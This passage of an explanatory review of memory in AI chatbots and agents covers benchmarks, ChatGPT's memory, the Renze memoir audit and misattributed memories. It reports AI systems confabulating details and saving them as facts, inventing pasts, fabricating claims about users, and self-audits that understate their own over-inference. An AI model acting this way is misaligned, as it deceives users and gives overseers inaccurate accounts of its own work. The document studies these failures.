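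Better extraction doesn't always help, however. The three versions of MemReader used the same answering model, so their scores can be compared directly:

| Version | Listed facts saved | Updates correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemReader-0.6B | 88.4% | 82.7% | 59.5% |
| MemReader-4B, first training stage | 93.6% | 90.8% | 56.3% |
| MemReader-4B, final | 96.6% | 94.6% | 57.0% |

The version that saved the fewest facts gave the most correct answers. All three versions scored lower than MemOS at answering, but the tests used different models. Kang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write and grade the answers, and copied the MemOS scores from the earlier tests with GPT-4o. They suggest that retrieval and the answering model may limit the scores. Saved falsehoods could also lower them. The final version ignored only 19% of the assistant's false statements, if Kang and colleagues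 calculated this measure as Chen and colleagues did.

A more direct test would be to put the correct memories into each store and ask the questions again. The improvement would show how many wrong answers came from errors in saving and updating.

Other new systems have had mixed results. The system in *TRUSTMEM* (2026) uses a verifier to check every change to the store, but it got only 46.8% of the updates right. MOSAIC, from *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), answered 73.1% of the questions correctly on the medium version. It used a newer model than the systems in the original test, so the better score may not be due to its memory design. Every HaluMem score also depends on a language model's judgement, as *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (2026) points out.

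### LoCoMo, and what invented conversations can test

LoCoMo, the test on which search missed 67% of the needed memories, also uses invented lives. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) created it for *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. They gave each of two GPT-3.5 chatbots a persona and up to 25 connected life events spread over 6 to 12 months, then had them talk to each other in up to 32 sessions. Human annotators edited nearly 15% of the messages to remove contradictions and match the planned events. The finished test has ten conversations of about 600 messages each.

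Some questions need a fact from one session, while others combine several sessions, involve dates or require general knowledge. *Adversarial* questions have no answer in the conversation and are meant to trick the model into giving one.

The 2024 results are F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer. People scored 87.9, and the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 51.6 with the whole conversation in its prompt. On adversarial questions, GPT-4 Turbo scored 15.7, while Llama 3 70B scored 80.0 with only the most recent part of the conversation. A model given more of the conversation had more material for a plausible wrong answer.

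The researchers also tested what kind of text to save. GPT-3.5 scored 43.3 when its prompt included five extracted facts about the speakers, and 38.8 when it included five excerpts from the dialogue. With ten session summaries it scored 32.0, even though the search had found the right session 84.7% of the time. The summaries had probably lost the details needed to answer the questions.

Scores have since risen a lot. A language model judged 89.4% of MOSAIC's answers correct, and the best version of MemReader scored 81.4%. But both evaluations leave out the adversarial questions, so they don't measure how often either system would invent an answer. LoCoMo is also short by current standards. Its conversations average about 16,600 tokens, and a context window can now hold one million, so a current model can read a whole conversation without a memory store.

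In scripted tests, researchers decide in advance what happened in each life, so they can identify exactly which facts a system missed or got wrong. They can't check a real person's chats as fully because nobody has a complete answer key for them.

The script can also make the task unrealistically easy. HaluMem has roughly one listed memory for every two exchanges, and its sessions are written partly to reveal those facts. Real users make jokes, ask for help with stories and mention other people's problems without explaining who those people are. Maharana and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations may not capture the nuances of real ones. A system that fails on scripted conversations has a real weakness, but one that scores well may still fail to pick out the right facts from ordinary chats.

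### How ChatGPT saves memories

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in April 2024. ChatGPT saved individual notes during a conversation, often when told to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that reads past chats and revises what ChatGPT remembers. In mid-2026, OpenAI announced a more capable version in *Dreaming*.

The new version is meant to keep memories current without the user's help. For example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip should be over. This would prevent ChatGPT from recommending restaurants in the wrong country. But if the user cancelled the trip without mentioning it, the update would replace a correct memory of the plan with a false memory that the trip took place.

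OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two versions of memory that users may see. "Improved memory" maintains a broad summary, while the older version keeps a list of separate saved memories. Depending on the user's plan and settings, ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

Users can read and correct the summary, but it doesn't include everything that ChatGPT may use. A list of sources sometimes appears below an answer, and it too may be incomplete. Removing a false memory can take several steps:

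- Deleting a chat doesn't delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it.
- Deleting a saved memory doesn't remove the same information from past chats.
- "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up, but leaves the source in place.

OpenAI's help pages differ on who decides what ChatGPT saves. *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* defines saved memories as details that users explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. *Memory in ChatGPT* also includes details that ChatGPT saves because they seem useful.

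### What 2,050 ChatGPT memories contain

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* that, in practice, ChatGPT made most of these decisions itself. They analysed chat histories that 80 people, mainly from Europe and the United States, had requested from OpenAI and donated. The histories contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the users. These are entries of the older kind, so the findings may not apply to the summaries that ChatGPT now writes in the background.

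The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They found a request in only 84 cases, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. The true share of unrequested memories may be somewhat lower, because users can ask in other words, such as "keep in mind". The search terms given in the paper are also all English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. Even so, requests were so rare that missed ones are unlikely to change the finding that ChatGPT created most memories unasked.

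#### What the 84% figure measures

Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". This sounds like the share of memories that are true, but it is an average word overlap. For each memory, the researchers calculated

overlap = words in the memory that also appear in the user's text / all words in the memory

The June message about the move shows why this score can't measure accuracy. Seven of the eight words in the false memory "User moved from York to Leeds in May" appear in the message, so it scores 88%. The correct memory "User lives in York" scores only 50%.

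The average also depends on how much text the researchers included. It was 47% with only the latest message, 63% with all the user's messages in the conversation, and 84% with the user's full history, including earlier memories. If ChatGPT had saved something false and later repeated it in another memory, the repetition would count as grounded in that last case.

A separate check is more informative. GPT-4o read the full history and rated how well it supported each memory:

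| Rating | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Two researchers rated 50 memories and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. Some memories with low ratings may be correct, because ChatGPT had read uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't receive. Others go beyond what the user said. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user could have been looking for a present for someone else.

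Dash and colleagues compared the chats only with the memories that ChatGPT saved, so their study doesn't show how many important facts ChatGPT missed. On HaluMem, missed facts were the larger problem for most systems.

GPT-4o classified 28% of the memories as containing personal data under European law, and 7% as containing data in specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. About half of the memories described a mental state, usually something the user wanted.

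### When a chatbot saves its own inventions

One of the ChatGPT memories seems to contain a detail that ChatGPT made up. A user asked it to give someone a more interesting occupation, apparently for a piece of fiction. The saved memory lists the new occupation as creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user had only ruled out a few options, so this one presumably came from ChatGPT's reply.

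This does no harm if the user likes the idea, but the same process can turn a confabulation into evidence. If the software extracts facts from Bettina's replies, it may save her unsupported remark as "Bettina wakes at three most mornings". When another user asks how she sleeps, the search will find this memory, the model will repeat it, and a faithfulness check will count the claim as fully supported.

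This can be useful for a fictional character because it keeps her answers consistent. For an assistant or a simulation of a real person, each repetition makes an error harder to detect. HaluMem measures how easily the loop can start by using traps, which are false statements by the assistant that the user never confirmed. On the medium version, the five systems with extraction scores saved between 19% and 55% of these statements.

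The Van Gogh chatbot could develop such a loop within a single conversation, because it reuses earlier exchanges when a similar question comes up. If its first answer included an invented visit from Theo, the chatbot could use that visit in the next one. Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola didn't test for this.

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* contrasts systems that extract facts when saving with systems that store the original conversation and extract facts only when needed. An extraction error is permanent in the first kind of system, but the second kind can reread the original. The original also contains details the chatbot made up, so the software needs to label each detail as coming from the user or the chatbot, and it shouldn't treat the chatbot's own statements as independent evidence.

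### Agents that save false lessons

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studies a similar loop in agents that write notes to themselves. The agents used Reflexion, a method in which a model that fails a task writes an explanation of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. If the explanation is wrong, the agent starts the next attempt with a false memory of the last one.

The researchers analysed old logs of GPT-3.5 doing simulated household tasks, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a coffee machine. Of 134 tasks, 50 had required at least one reflection. To find agents that were stuck, they calculated a repetition rate:

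repetition rate = reflections that nearly copy an earlier one / (all reflections − 1)

The rate was at least 0.5 in 16 of the 50 tasks, and none of the 121 reflections from these tasks named the correct object. All 14 reflections from the task with the mug were about a tomato and a microwave, although the agent received the correct instructions before every attempt.

Dixit and colleagues count a reflection as a confabulation if it leaves out the correct object. This test is crude, because a vague but true note such as "I should search more carefully" would count as one.

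In logs from other kinds of task, the researchers found that agents got stuck on 82% of the shopping tasks that had required reflections, but only 17% of the programming tasks. They think feedback caused the difference. The shopping agents learned only whether they had succeeded, while the programming agents also saw which test their code had failed.

#### The remedy and its results

The researchers used a program instead of the model to find what went wrong. The program searched the log for repeated actions and actions that had no effect, then gave the model this list along with the original task. On the 16 household tasks, the share of reflections that named the correct object rose to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The first improvement isn't surprising, since the new prompt includes the task and an instruction to name the exact objects.

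The agents still solved only 3 of the 16 tasks within ten attempts. With no memory, they solved 2, each on the first attempt, compared with 7 and 8 attempts in the original logs. Dixit and colleagues take these two tasks as evidence that false memories can be worse than none, and attribute most of the other failures to the model's limited abilities.

The results are hard to reconcile, though, because the paper lists an original solution time of ten attempts or fewer for 12 of the 16 tasks, yet counts none as solved within ten. If the times are right, the original agents did better with their supposedly false memories than the later agents did without memories. A mismatch between the old logs and the task names could explain this, and also why none of the 121 reflections named the right object. The study shows how a reflection can keep an agent stuck, but the study's error rates need checking.

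### Checking a memory before saving it

MOSAIC is designed to catch false information before storing it. It retrieves the memories closest to a new fact and uses a model to check for contradictions. It can then update the old memory, reject the new fact, or flag both for a person to review.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues planted 50 errors in medical guidelines on high blood pressure. One error changed the target from below 130/80 to below 160/100. MOSAIC detected 33 of the 50, while six other memory systems detected between 1 and 7. The comparison favours MOSAIC because it used a newer model and the others have no comparable check when saving. About 60% of the errors it missed contradicted facts that its search for related memories didn't find. In the rest, the wrong number was plausible enough to pass the check.

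Guidelines are easier to check than conversations because people's lives change. If a user moves from Leeds to York, the new memory "User lives in York" contradicts the stored memory "User lives in Leeds", but rejecting it would be a mistake. If the model recorded the move backwards, as from York to Leeds, the memory would pass because it contradicts nothing in the store. To catch that error, the software would have to compare the new memory with the user's original message before saving it.

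## Invented detail in accounts of real lives

A memory needs more detail than most records of a real life contain. Suppose the only trace of a woman's first job is a line in her CV: "Assistant, Hull Central Library, summer 1994." Years later, her family asks a chatbot that portrays her for a memory of that summer, and the model writes:

> It's a wet Tuesday in July, and Mrs Hargreaves has left me alone at the front desk for the first time. The floor smells of polish. My hands shake as I stamp the first book, but by closing time I don't want to go home.

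The job, the library and the season come from the CV. The model made up the weather, the weekday, Mrs Hargreaves, the polish, the nerves and the happy ending.

### Why a model fills the gaps

*The relationship between hippocampal subfield volumes and autobiographical memory persistence* describes a method that psychologists use to score how people recall their own past. Raters count five kinds of detail as part of a remembered episode: what happened and who was there, the time, the place, what the person perceived, and what they thought and felt. General facts and ongoing circumstances don't count. By this method the CV line contains no memory, because it describes a job, not an event. To turn it into a scene, the model needs at least a specific place, a companion and a feeling, and records of a person's life rarely supply all three.

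Each added detail is another chance to be wrong. If five invented details each had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

Language models often guess when they could say that they don't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. The first is that some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but knowing a million birthdays doesn't help it work out another one. The researchers prove that, after initial training, the share of such facts a model gets wrong should be at least roughly the share that appears only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Some details, such as the name of a librarian in Hull in 1994, may not appear in the training data at all.

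The second reason is that most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the chance of being right is p, a guess scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores none, so developers who optimise for these tests reward guessing. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in January, June and July, but the birthday is in autumn.

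How often a model invents a past of its own, such as a pet or a recent breakup, depends on the request too. *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) found almost no cases in a first test. When users described an experience and asked the model to respond in kind, it invented a past in about 40% of its turns. It still did so in 22% of turns under a plain assistant prompt, so role-play instructions don't fully explain the invention.

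People also fill gaps. Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, model human recall as a form of RAG. In their simulation, one part of the brain stores the gist of an event and a few surprising details, and another part predicts the rest, which makes memories more like what usually happens. But the gist comes from an event the person lived through, whereas the model writing about the library has only the CV line and its predictions.

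### The 366-day book

Heather Renze, an early employee of the software company Evernote, made a gift book with a personal story for every day of the year. She drafted it in 2025, mostly in July and August, with several OpenAI models. The entries average 543 words, and each combines a first-person scene with a lesson. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, August 2026) checks all 366 scenes against the records of her life.

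The models that wrote the book did not have those records. Their documented inputs were a template, two example days containing some personal facts, and a quote for each day. They may have used other facts from the conversation or their training data, but no log shows which ones.

For the audit, agents based on Anthropic's Claude compared each entry's central scene with two memoirs, a ledger of anecdotes, 353,000 words of Renze's writing and talks, and some smaller sources. They gave each scene one of four verdicts:

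| Verdict | Meaning | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records support the specific scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | The setting or person is real, but the scene is invented | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records anchors the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The records show that a claim is false | 19 | 5.2% |

Most of the verified scenes are public career facts, such as joining Evernote as employee number eight, or stories Renze had told in public for years.

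Some of the contradicted scenes seem to extend real facts in the most predictable direction. Renze did live on a sailboat in Mexico and in an RV at Disney World, and one of the 12 verified entries is about this. Another entry mentions an RV trip to Disney "with the kids". Children are obvious companions for such a trip, but Renze has none. Other entries have her sailing across oceans or preparing to sail to New Zealand, as someone who lives on a boat might.

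The same falsehoods came up on several days. Renze used keyword searches to count how often nine of them appeared, but the counts are upper limits. For example, the search for an invented car accident in adulthood also flagged the verified entry about a real accident in her teens.

#### What the failure rate includes

Renze adds up the last three rows of the table and reports that 354 of the 366 days, or 96.7%, failed verification. A true event that nobody wrote down also fails, so only the 19 contradicted days, about 5% of the total, are proven false. The audit can't measure the real share of invented scenes, but that share is probably much closer to 97% than to 5%, because the models had so little information to work from.

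Renze could presumably have said whether many of the scenes took place, but she gave written rulings on only four points, and language models decided the rest. She was also auditing her own book, and the results cover one life and one way of producing the text. A person with fewer published stories might have had even fewer scenes verified.

To test the verdicts, two more language-model raters each checked a random sample of 60 days. They agreed with the original audit on whether a scene was verified for 95% and 98.3% of the days. But a rater that failed every scene without reading it would have agreed on about 97% of the whole book, and the rater with 98.3% agreement did fail all 60 of its scenes. The other rater verified two scenes and the original audit verified three in the same sample, with only one in common. The ratings therefore support the finding that very few scenes can be verified,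 but not the audit's choice of which ones.

Agreement on all four verdicts was lower, at 63.3% and 81.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.387 and 0.573. The main difficulty was telling weak from unverified. In one entry, Renze works 80-hour weeks at Evernote. The job is real, but the hours aren't in any record. The scene was rated unverified in the original audit, and both re-raters rated it weak.

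Renze's figures don't quite support her conclusion that real settings with invented scenes are the most common failure in every rating. One re-rater put 26 scenes in each of the two categories, and in a later blind rating of 60 original entries, 43 were unverified and 16 weak.

### Newer models, and the author's records

Renze then had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 write new entries for 60 of the days from the same template, examples and quotes. In a third version, GPT-5.4 also received extracts from her records. New raters checked these entries and the 60 originals without knowing which version they were reading.

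| Version | Verified | Weak | Unverified | Failed verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original entries from 2025 | 1 | 16 | 43 | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4, same inputs | 0 | 1 | 59 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, same inputs | 0 | 14 | 46 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 with extracts from her records | 10 | 26 | 24 | 83.3% |

The two scores of 100% are weak evidence of the newer models' quality, because no model, however capable, can determine what happened on an afternoon that appears in neither its prompt nor its training data. The models could have left the scene out, but the template required one.

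The extracts helped, but 50 of the 60 scenes still failed. A crude search may be part of the reason. The software took up to six keywords from the day's quote and selected the six three-line passages that contained the most of them. A quote about patience would bring up passages that contain the word "patience" but may not include a usable story. Embedding search, or a search for complete anecdotes, might have worked better.

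The third version also differed in instructing GPT-5.4 to use only material that the extracts supported, to say when it didn't know, and not to invent people or events. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the records and how much from the instructions.

The scoring also penalized honest answers, because Renze told the raters to mark an entry as unverified if it asserted nothing checkable. If GPT-5.4 followed its instructions and admitted that it had no story for a day, the entry would count as a failure, just like an invented scene. The raters also saw only short extracts selected by the same keyword method, so they could have marked true scenes as unverified when the evidence was elsewhere in the records. The comparison between versions is therefore more reliable than the 83.3% figure.

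Renze also discloses that she discarded a first round of ratings because the agent that wrote the entries had rated them too, and that an earlier draft of the paper wrongly said people had assigned all the audit's verdicts.

### Guessing at a user from three facts

An assistant that writes about its user faces similar gaps. In *The Personalization Mirage* (August 2026), Sun, Zhang and Sheng tested how 12 models fill them. They created 150 users and gave the models three facts about each. One user is a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing at the weekend, and has a cat called Pixel that knocked over a coffee.

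The models then did six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, split the responses into 143,616 claims about the users and sorted them into four groups:

- **Grounded** claims restate a fact, such as that the user enjoys rock climbing.
- **Reasonable** claims take one common-sense step. Someone who watches anime until four in the morning might be a night owl.
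- **Stereotype** claims apply a generalisation about a group, such as that a software engineer's home has a modern, functional design.
- **Fabricated** claims have no basis in the facts. One response said that the climber with the cat wanted to meet someone with the same passion for adventure.

The last two groups count as *over-inference*:

over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) / all claims

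The rate averaged 41.6%, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inferred.

Under this strict definition, a claim counts as over-inferred even if it is true of the user and the task implies it. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary, for example, a statement that they are planning a weekend trip counts against the model.

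The prompts also encouraged invention, since they told the models to be "specific and personalized". The rate depended heavily on what the user asked for:

| Task | Over-inference rate |
|---|---|
| Describe what you think my home looks like | 57.8% |
| Write a convincing letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
| Say what you think stresses me most | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 38.7% |
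| Write a dating profile | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift for $100 | 27.0% |

The user who asks about their home has invited a guess and will know at once if it's wrong. The letter is more worrying despite its lower rate, because a future employer may believe an invented claim of "exceptional leadership". The range of 35% to 49% is not an estimate for ordinary conversations, because the study doesn't separate harmless guesses from harmful ones and an assistant that knows more than three facts might guess less.

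A small pilot suggests what could happen if an assistant saved its guesses. Over eight rounds of conversation with two users, GPT-5.5's list of inferred attributes grew from an average of 18.5 entries to 125. The model kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models were instructed to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them, which explains some of the growth. But Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model removed a guess because the user had contradicted it.

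#### Why self-audits misled

The researchers also had each model sort the claims in its own responses. The models that reported the least over-inference were often the ones with the most, according to the judge. Four of the 12 show the range:

| Model | Over-inference by its own count | Over-inference by the judge's count | Ability to rank its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% | 0.58 |
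| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% | 0.81 |

Sun and colleagues think the models apply different standards. A lenient model labels the engineer's modern home a reasonable inference, while a strict one labels it a stereotype. If they are right, the self-reported figure measures strictness more than behaviour. A developer who chose the model with the lowest figure would have chosen Qwen3-8B.

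Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two counts was −0.60. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide (−0.90 to +0.06), so there may be no correlation. Whether the correlation is negative or absent, the self-reports are a poor basis for choosing a model.

Self-audit rates are more useful for comparing responses from the same model. The last column of the table shows how often a model's self-audit gives the higher rate to the worse of two responses, where 0.5 is chance. A developer using Claude Opus 4.6 could reasonably check the responses that the model rates worst. With Qwen3-8B, this would be little better than picking responses at random.

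### Does invention make a character believable?

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) defend invented detail in *Confabulation*. They argue that people also use stories to fill gaps and make sense of events, so removing this tendency from models could make the models worse at communicating. They used a classifier to score how much a reply reads like a story. In three collections of dialogue, replies containing unsupported claims scored higher than truthful ones, and more story-like replies tended to be more coherent.

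The data support the argument only weakly. In the collection where ChatGPT wrote the unsupported replies, the averages were 0.655 and 0.638, a tiny difference. The gap was much larger in another collection, at 0.620 against 0.518, but people had written those replies. The link with coherence is also very faint, with a pseudo-R² of 0.004, so how story-like a reply is barely predicts how coherent it is. The researchers didn't ask readers whether they found the replies believable.

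For fictional characters, invented detail can be defended without these numbers. Tang and Guo found that detailed scenes helped models play their characters, and an invented past misleads nobody as long as users know the character is fictional. The same is true of a simulated future self if the user understands that the stories about life at 60 are imagined.

The scholar Saidiya Hartman uses informed speculation to write about enslaved people whom the archives barely mention, a practice she calls critical fabulation. Sui, Duede and colleagues tested whether language models could help with this in *Critical Confabulation* (2025). They used a collection of Black writing to assemble timelines for 156 little-known people, hid one event at a time, and had models guess it from the other events and the approximate date. They then compared embeddings to judge whether the guess was similar enough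 to the real event.

The best model, GPT-5-chat, succeeded 59.7% of the time with its most successful prompt, and most models stayed below 50%. The average depended on the kind of event:

| Hidden event | Guesses similar to the real event |
|---|---|
| A role, such as a job | 44.8% |
| A relationship | 41.4% |
| An action | 37.8% |
| An observation | 36.2% |
| A thought, opinion or change of mind | 24.9% |

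Models had the most trouble guessing a person's inner life, even with real events before and after the gap. Yet they can easily add thoughts and feelings, such as Van Gogh's irresistible fervour. The researchers want models to offer scholars several possibilities and never present one as fact. Used this way, guesses can be useful even if more than half are wrong.

The defence fails when someone will take the scene as a record of a real life, as with memoirs, letters of recommendation, an assistant's notes on its user, and chatbots that portray a dead relative. A vivid detail then does harm because it is believable. The invented Mrs Hargreaves makes the library story sound more authentic, so the family is less likely to question it and may later repeat it as something their mother told them. A museum's simulated Van Gogh is an intermediate case, because visitors know they are talking to a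 simulation but can't tell which parts of an answer come from his letters.

### Ways to reduce the harm

**Grounding in records.** Renze's third version shows that records help, but a model with six short extracts still writes many scenes that they don't support. For the book, she plans to collect true anecdotes from her records and, wherever none fits, rewrite the entry to keep the lesson but drop the scene, so that it can't contain a false one. Her rulings override any model's verdict. She hasn't tested how readers respond.

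**Marking invented passages.** Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each piece of stored information as stated by the user, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. In the library memory, the job would be labelled as stated and Mrs Hargreaves as generated. "She dealt with borrowers" might be labelled as inferred, with a link to the CV line.

The labels also have to reach the model that answers, and then the user. The Van Gogh system labeled its diary fictional when it created the memories but not when it used them. Sui and colleagues also call for tracking where each detail came from, but neither they nor Sun and colleagues tested whether labels change models' answers or users' beliefs.

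It can be easy to stop a model from inventing a past for itself. When Chen added an instruction telling the model that it had no past, the share of turns with an invented one fell from 39% to 1%. An unrelated instruction had no such effect. A chatbot that portrays a real person has to make a finer distinction, because it should recall the documented parts of that person's life and decline to supply only the rest.

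In *MusicTwins*, Liessens Dujardin and Miao (2026) trained a model to answer questions about music in the voice of a particular Reddit user, based on a summary of that person and a store of their posts. The training included questions about experiences the posts never mention, for which the right answer was a brief refusal in the person's own voice. On 50 such questions about ten people who were not in the training data, correct refusals rose from 40% to 58%. The confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40, so the result is only suggestive.

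Teaching a model to refuse can make it too cautious. On a separate set of questions about four other people, the first stage of training raised correct refusals from 35.7% to 85.7%. But the model's score for predicting how someone would respond to unfamiliar music, where the researchers wanted a guess, fell from 42.2 to 29.2. Further training raised this score to 50.0 and correct refusals to 92.9%, so a model can improve at both.

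Tests can also encourage gaps by making wrong answers cost something. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right is worth

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only if p is above 0.75. The model might still name the library where the woman worked, because it is in the CV, but it would lose points on average by naming her supervisor.

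## Memories credited to the wrong person, time or source

Misattribution can be harder to detect than confabulation. If Bettina claims a user's fear of lifts as her own, a search of the store will find that fear and seem to confirm her answer.

### How people tell where a memory came from

Psychologists use the term *source monitoring* for how people work out where a memory came from. The encyclopaedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives everyday examples, such as deciding whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it. A trivial failure is telling a joke to the person who told it to you. After a long chat, people may also be unsure whether an idea was theirs or the chatbot's.

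*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework in which people infer a memory's source from its qualities. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) summarises the main cues. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. For example, someone who remembers the taste of a tablet probably took it.

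These cues don't work on synthetic memories, because a language model can write sensory detail for any event, real or invented. In the library memory, the invented smell of polish is more vivid than the recorded line from the CV. The model that answers the user has only the text in its prompt, so it can reliably identify a memory's source only if the software stored the source and included it in the prompt.

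Models can also lose track of sources within a single conversation. Ranjan and colleagues tested six open models on pairs of words. In some pairs the user supplied both words, and in others the model made up the second. When asked for the source immediately, the models always recognised their own words. When asked after a whole block of pairs, they correctly identified the source of about 66% of the supplied words and 48% of their own, where guessing would give 50%.

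Without feedback on their answers, the models credited the user with about 62% of the words they had made up themselves, a bias the average doesn't show. An assistant with the same bias could treat its own guess as something the user had said. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Six kinds of misattribution

| What gets confused | Example | What the software needs to record |
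|---|---|---|
| A user's fact and the character's | A user fears lifts, and Bettina says that she does | Whom the memory is about |
| Two users | An assistant reminds Bob of Alice's dentist appointment | Which user it belongs to |
| Two projects | A user asks about a cookbook and gets advice on their novel | Which project it belongs to |
| Past and present | An assistant orders flowers to the user's old address | When it was true |
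| Invented and recorded | A family hears about Mrs Hargreaves as if she were in the CV | Whether a person recorded it or a model wrote it |
| Training knowledge and stored memory | A simulated Van Gogh credits a letter with a fact that isn't in it | Which passage supports it |

Errors about a memory's source are the hardest to detect. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that when the retrieved text and the model's training data agree, the answer looks the same whichever one the model used. The difference shows only when the two disagree. For example, Landwehr and colleagues' Sherlock Holmes character cited memories that didn't support his claims, and did so more often than Amina Osei, a character they invented.

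### How the owner gets lost

The owner of a memory can disappear at several points between the conversation and the answer.

Attribution can first be lost during extraction, when the model writes the memory. Suppose a user writes, "My sister thinks I should give up gluten." A model told to keep memories short may save "Should give up gluten", which leaves out whose opinion this is and whom it concerns.

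Memory systems can drop a speaker's doubts when they rewrite a remark for storage. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, tentative remarks about a colleague's promotion. Both recorded the remarks as fact every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

Software can also drop an owner that it recorded correctly. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a bug in which a system extracted a fact from Alice's note about a meeting but left the new memory's owner field empty. The software treated memories without an owner as shared, so another user, Bob, could find Alice's meeting by searching for the person she was meeting. The developers caught the bug before it affected any outside users and fixed it with one line of code that copies the owner to the new memory.

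Rewriting a memory in the first person removes another clue about whose memory it is, because "I" could refer to the user, the character or the writer of a letter.

The search adds to these errors because two sentences about allergies have similar embeddings no matter who has the allergy. The LoCoMo test includes several speakers who share a first name with someone in another conversation. Deng and Sinchaisri put all ten conversations into one store and asked about these speakers. In 54% of cases, the prompt contained a fact from a namesake's conversation.

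#### Two allergies in one store

In March, a user called Priya tells Bettina, "I'm allergic to hazelnuts." Bettina's backstory already includes an allergy to penicillin. If the software stores no labels, the search returns two lines:

- I'm allergic to hazelnuts.
- I'm allergic to penicillin.

In May, Priya asks, "Do you remember what I'm allergic to?" Both lines match her question about equally well, so the model may answer hazelnuts, penicillin or both. A faithfulness check would pass all three answers, but only one is accurate, and a wrong answer could make Priya ill.

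With source labels, the same store might contain these entries. The third is a later remark by Priya about her son.

| Memory | About | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya is allergic to hazelnuts | Priya | Priya, in conversation | 3 March 2026 |
| Bettina is allergic to penicillin | Bettina | Backstory written by a model | Before launch |
| Leo is allergic to eggs | Leo | Priya, in conversation | 10 April 2026 |

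The software can now work out that "I" in the question means Priya and search only for memories about her. If she asks what Bettina is allergic to, it can search for memories about Bettina instead.

A label with only the speaker's name doesn't show whom a memory is about. Priya is the source of two memories, but one of them is about Leo's allergy. The memory system in *SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) stores both a *source*, who provided the information, and an *owner*, whom it concerns.

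### Two documented cases

In a January 2026 blog post, *LLM enshittification mechanism #1*, Mark Carrigan describes asking GPT-5.2 about a book draft. The model kept talking about a different book. Carrigan thought this was an unusually extensive hallucination until he recognised another of his projects, which he had discussed in a separate chat a month earlier.

He suspects that the word "book" was enough to bring up the earlier conversation. GPT-5.2 gave a similar explanation, but only after he showed it his post, which already contained his own. Neither explanation is based on a log of what ChatGPT put in the prompt, so the cause remains uncertain.

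Carrigan also found saved memories that were false, including that he has a son and that he takes a supplement for ADHD. They could be confabulations, or true facts about someone he had mentioned. Without a link to the original message, he can't easily find out which.

In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) reports a subtler case from that spring. He uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The result also included a large sign for Half Moon Bay, the Californian town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign matched the setting and that he had mentioned the town before.

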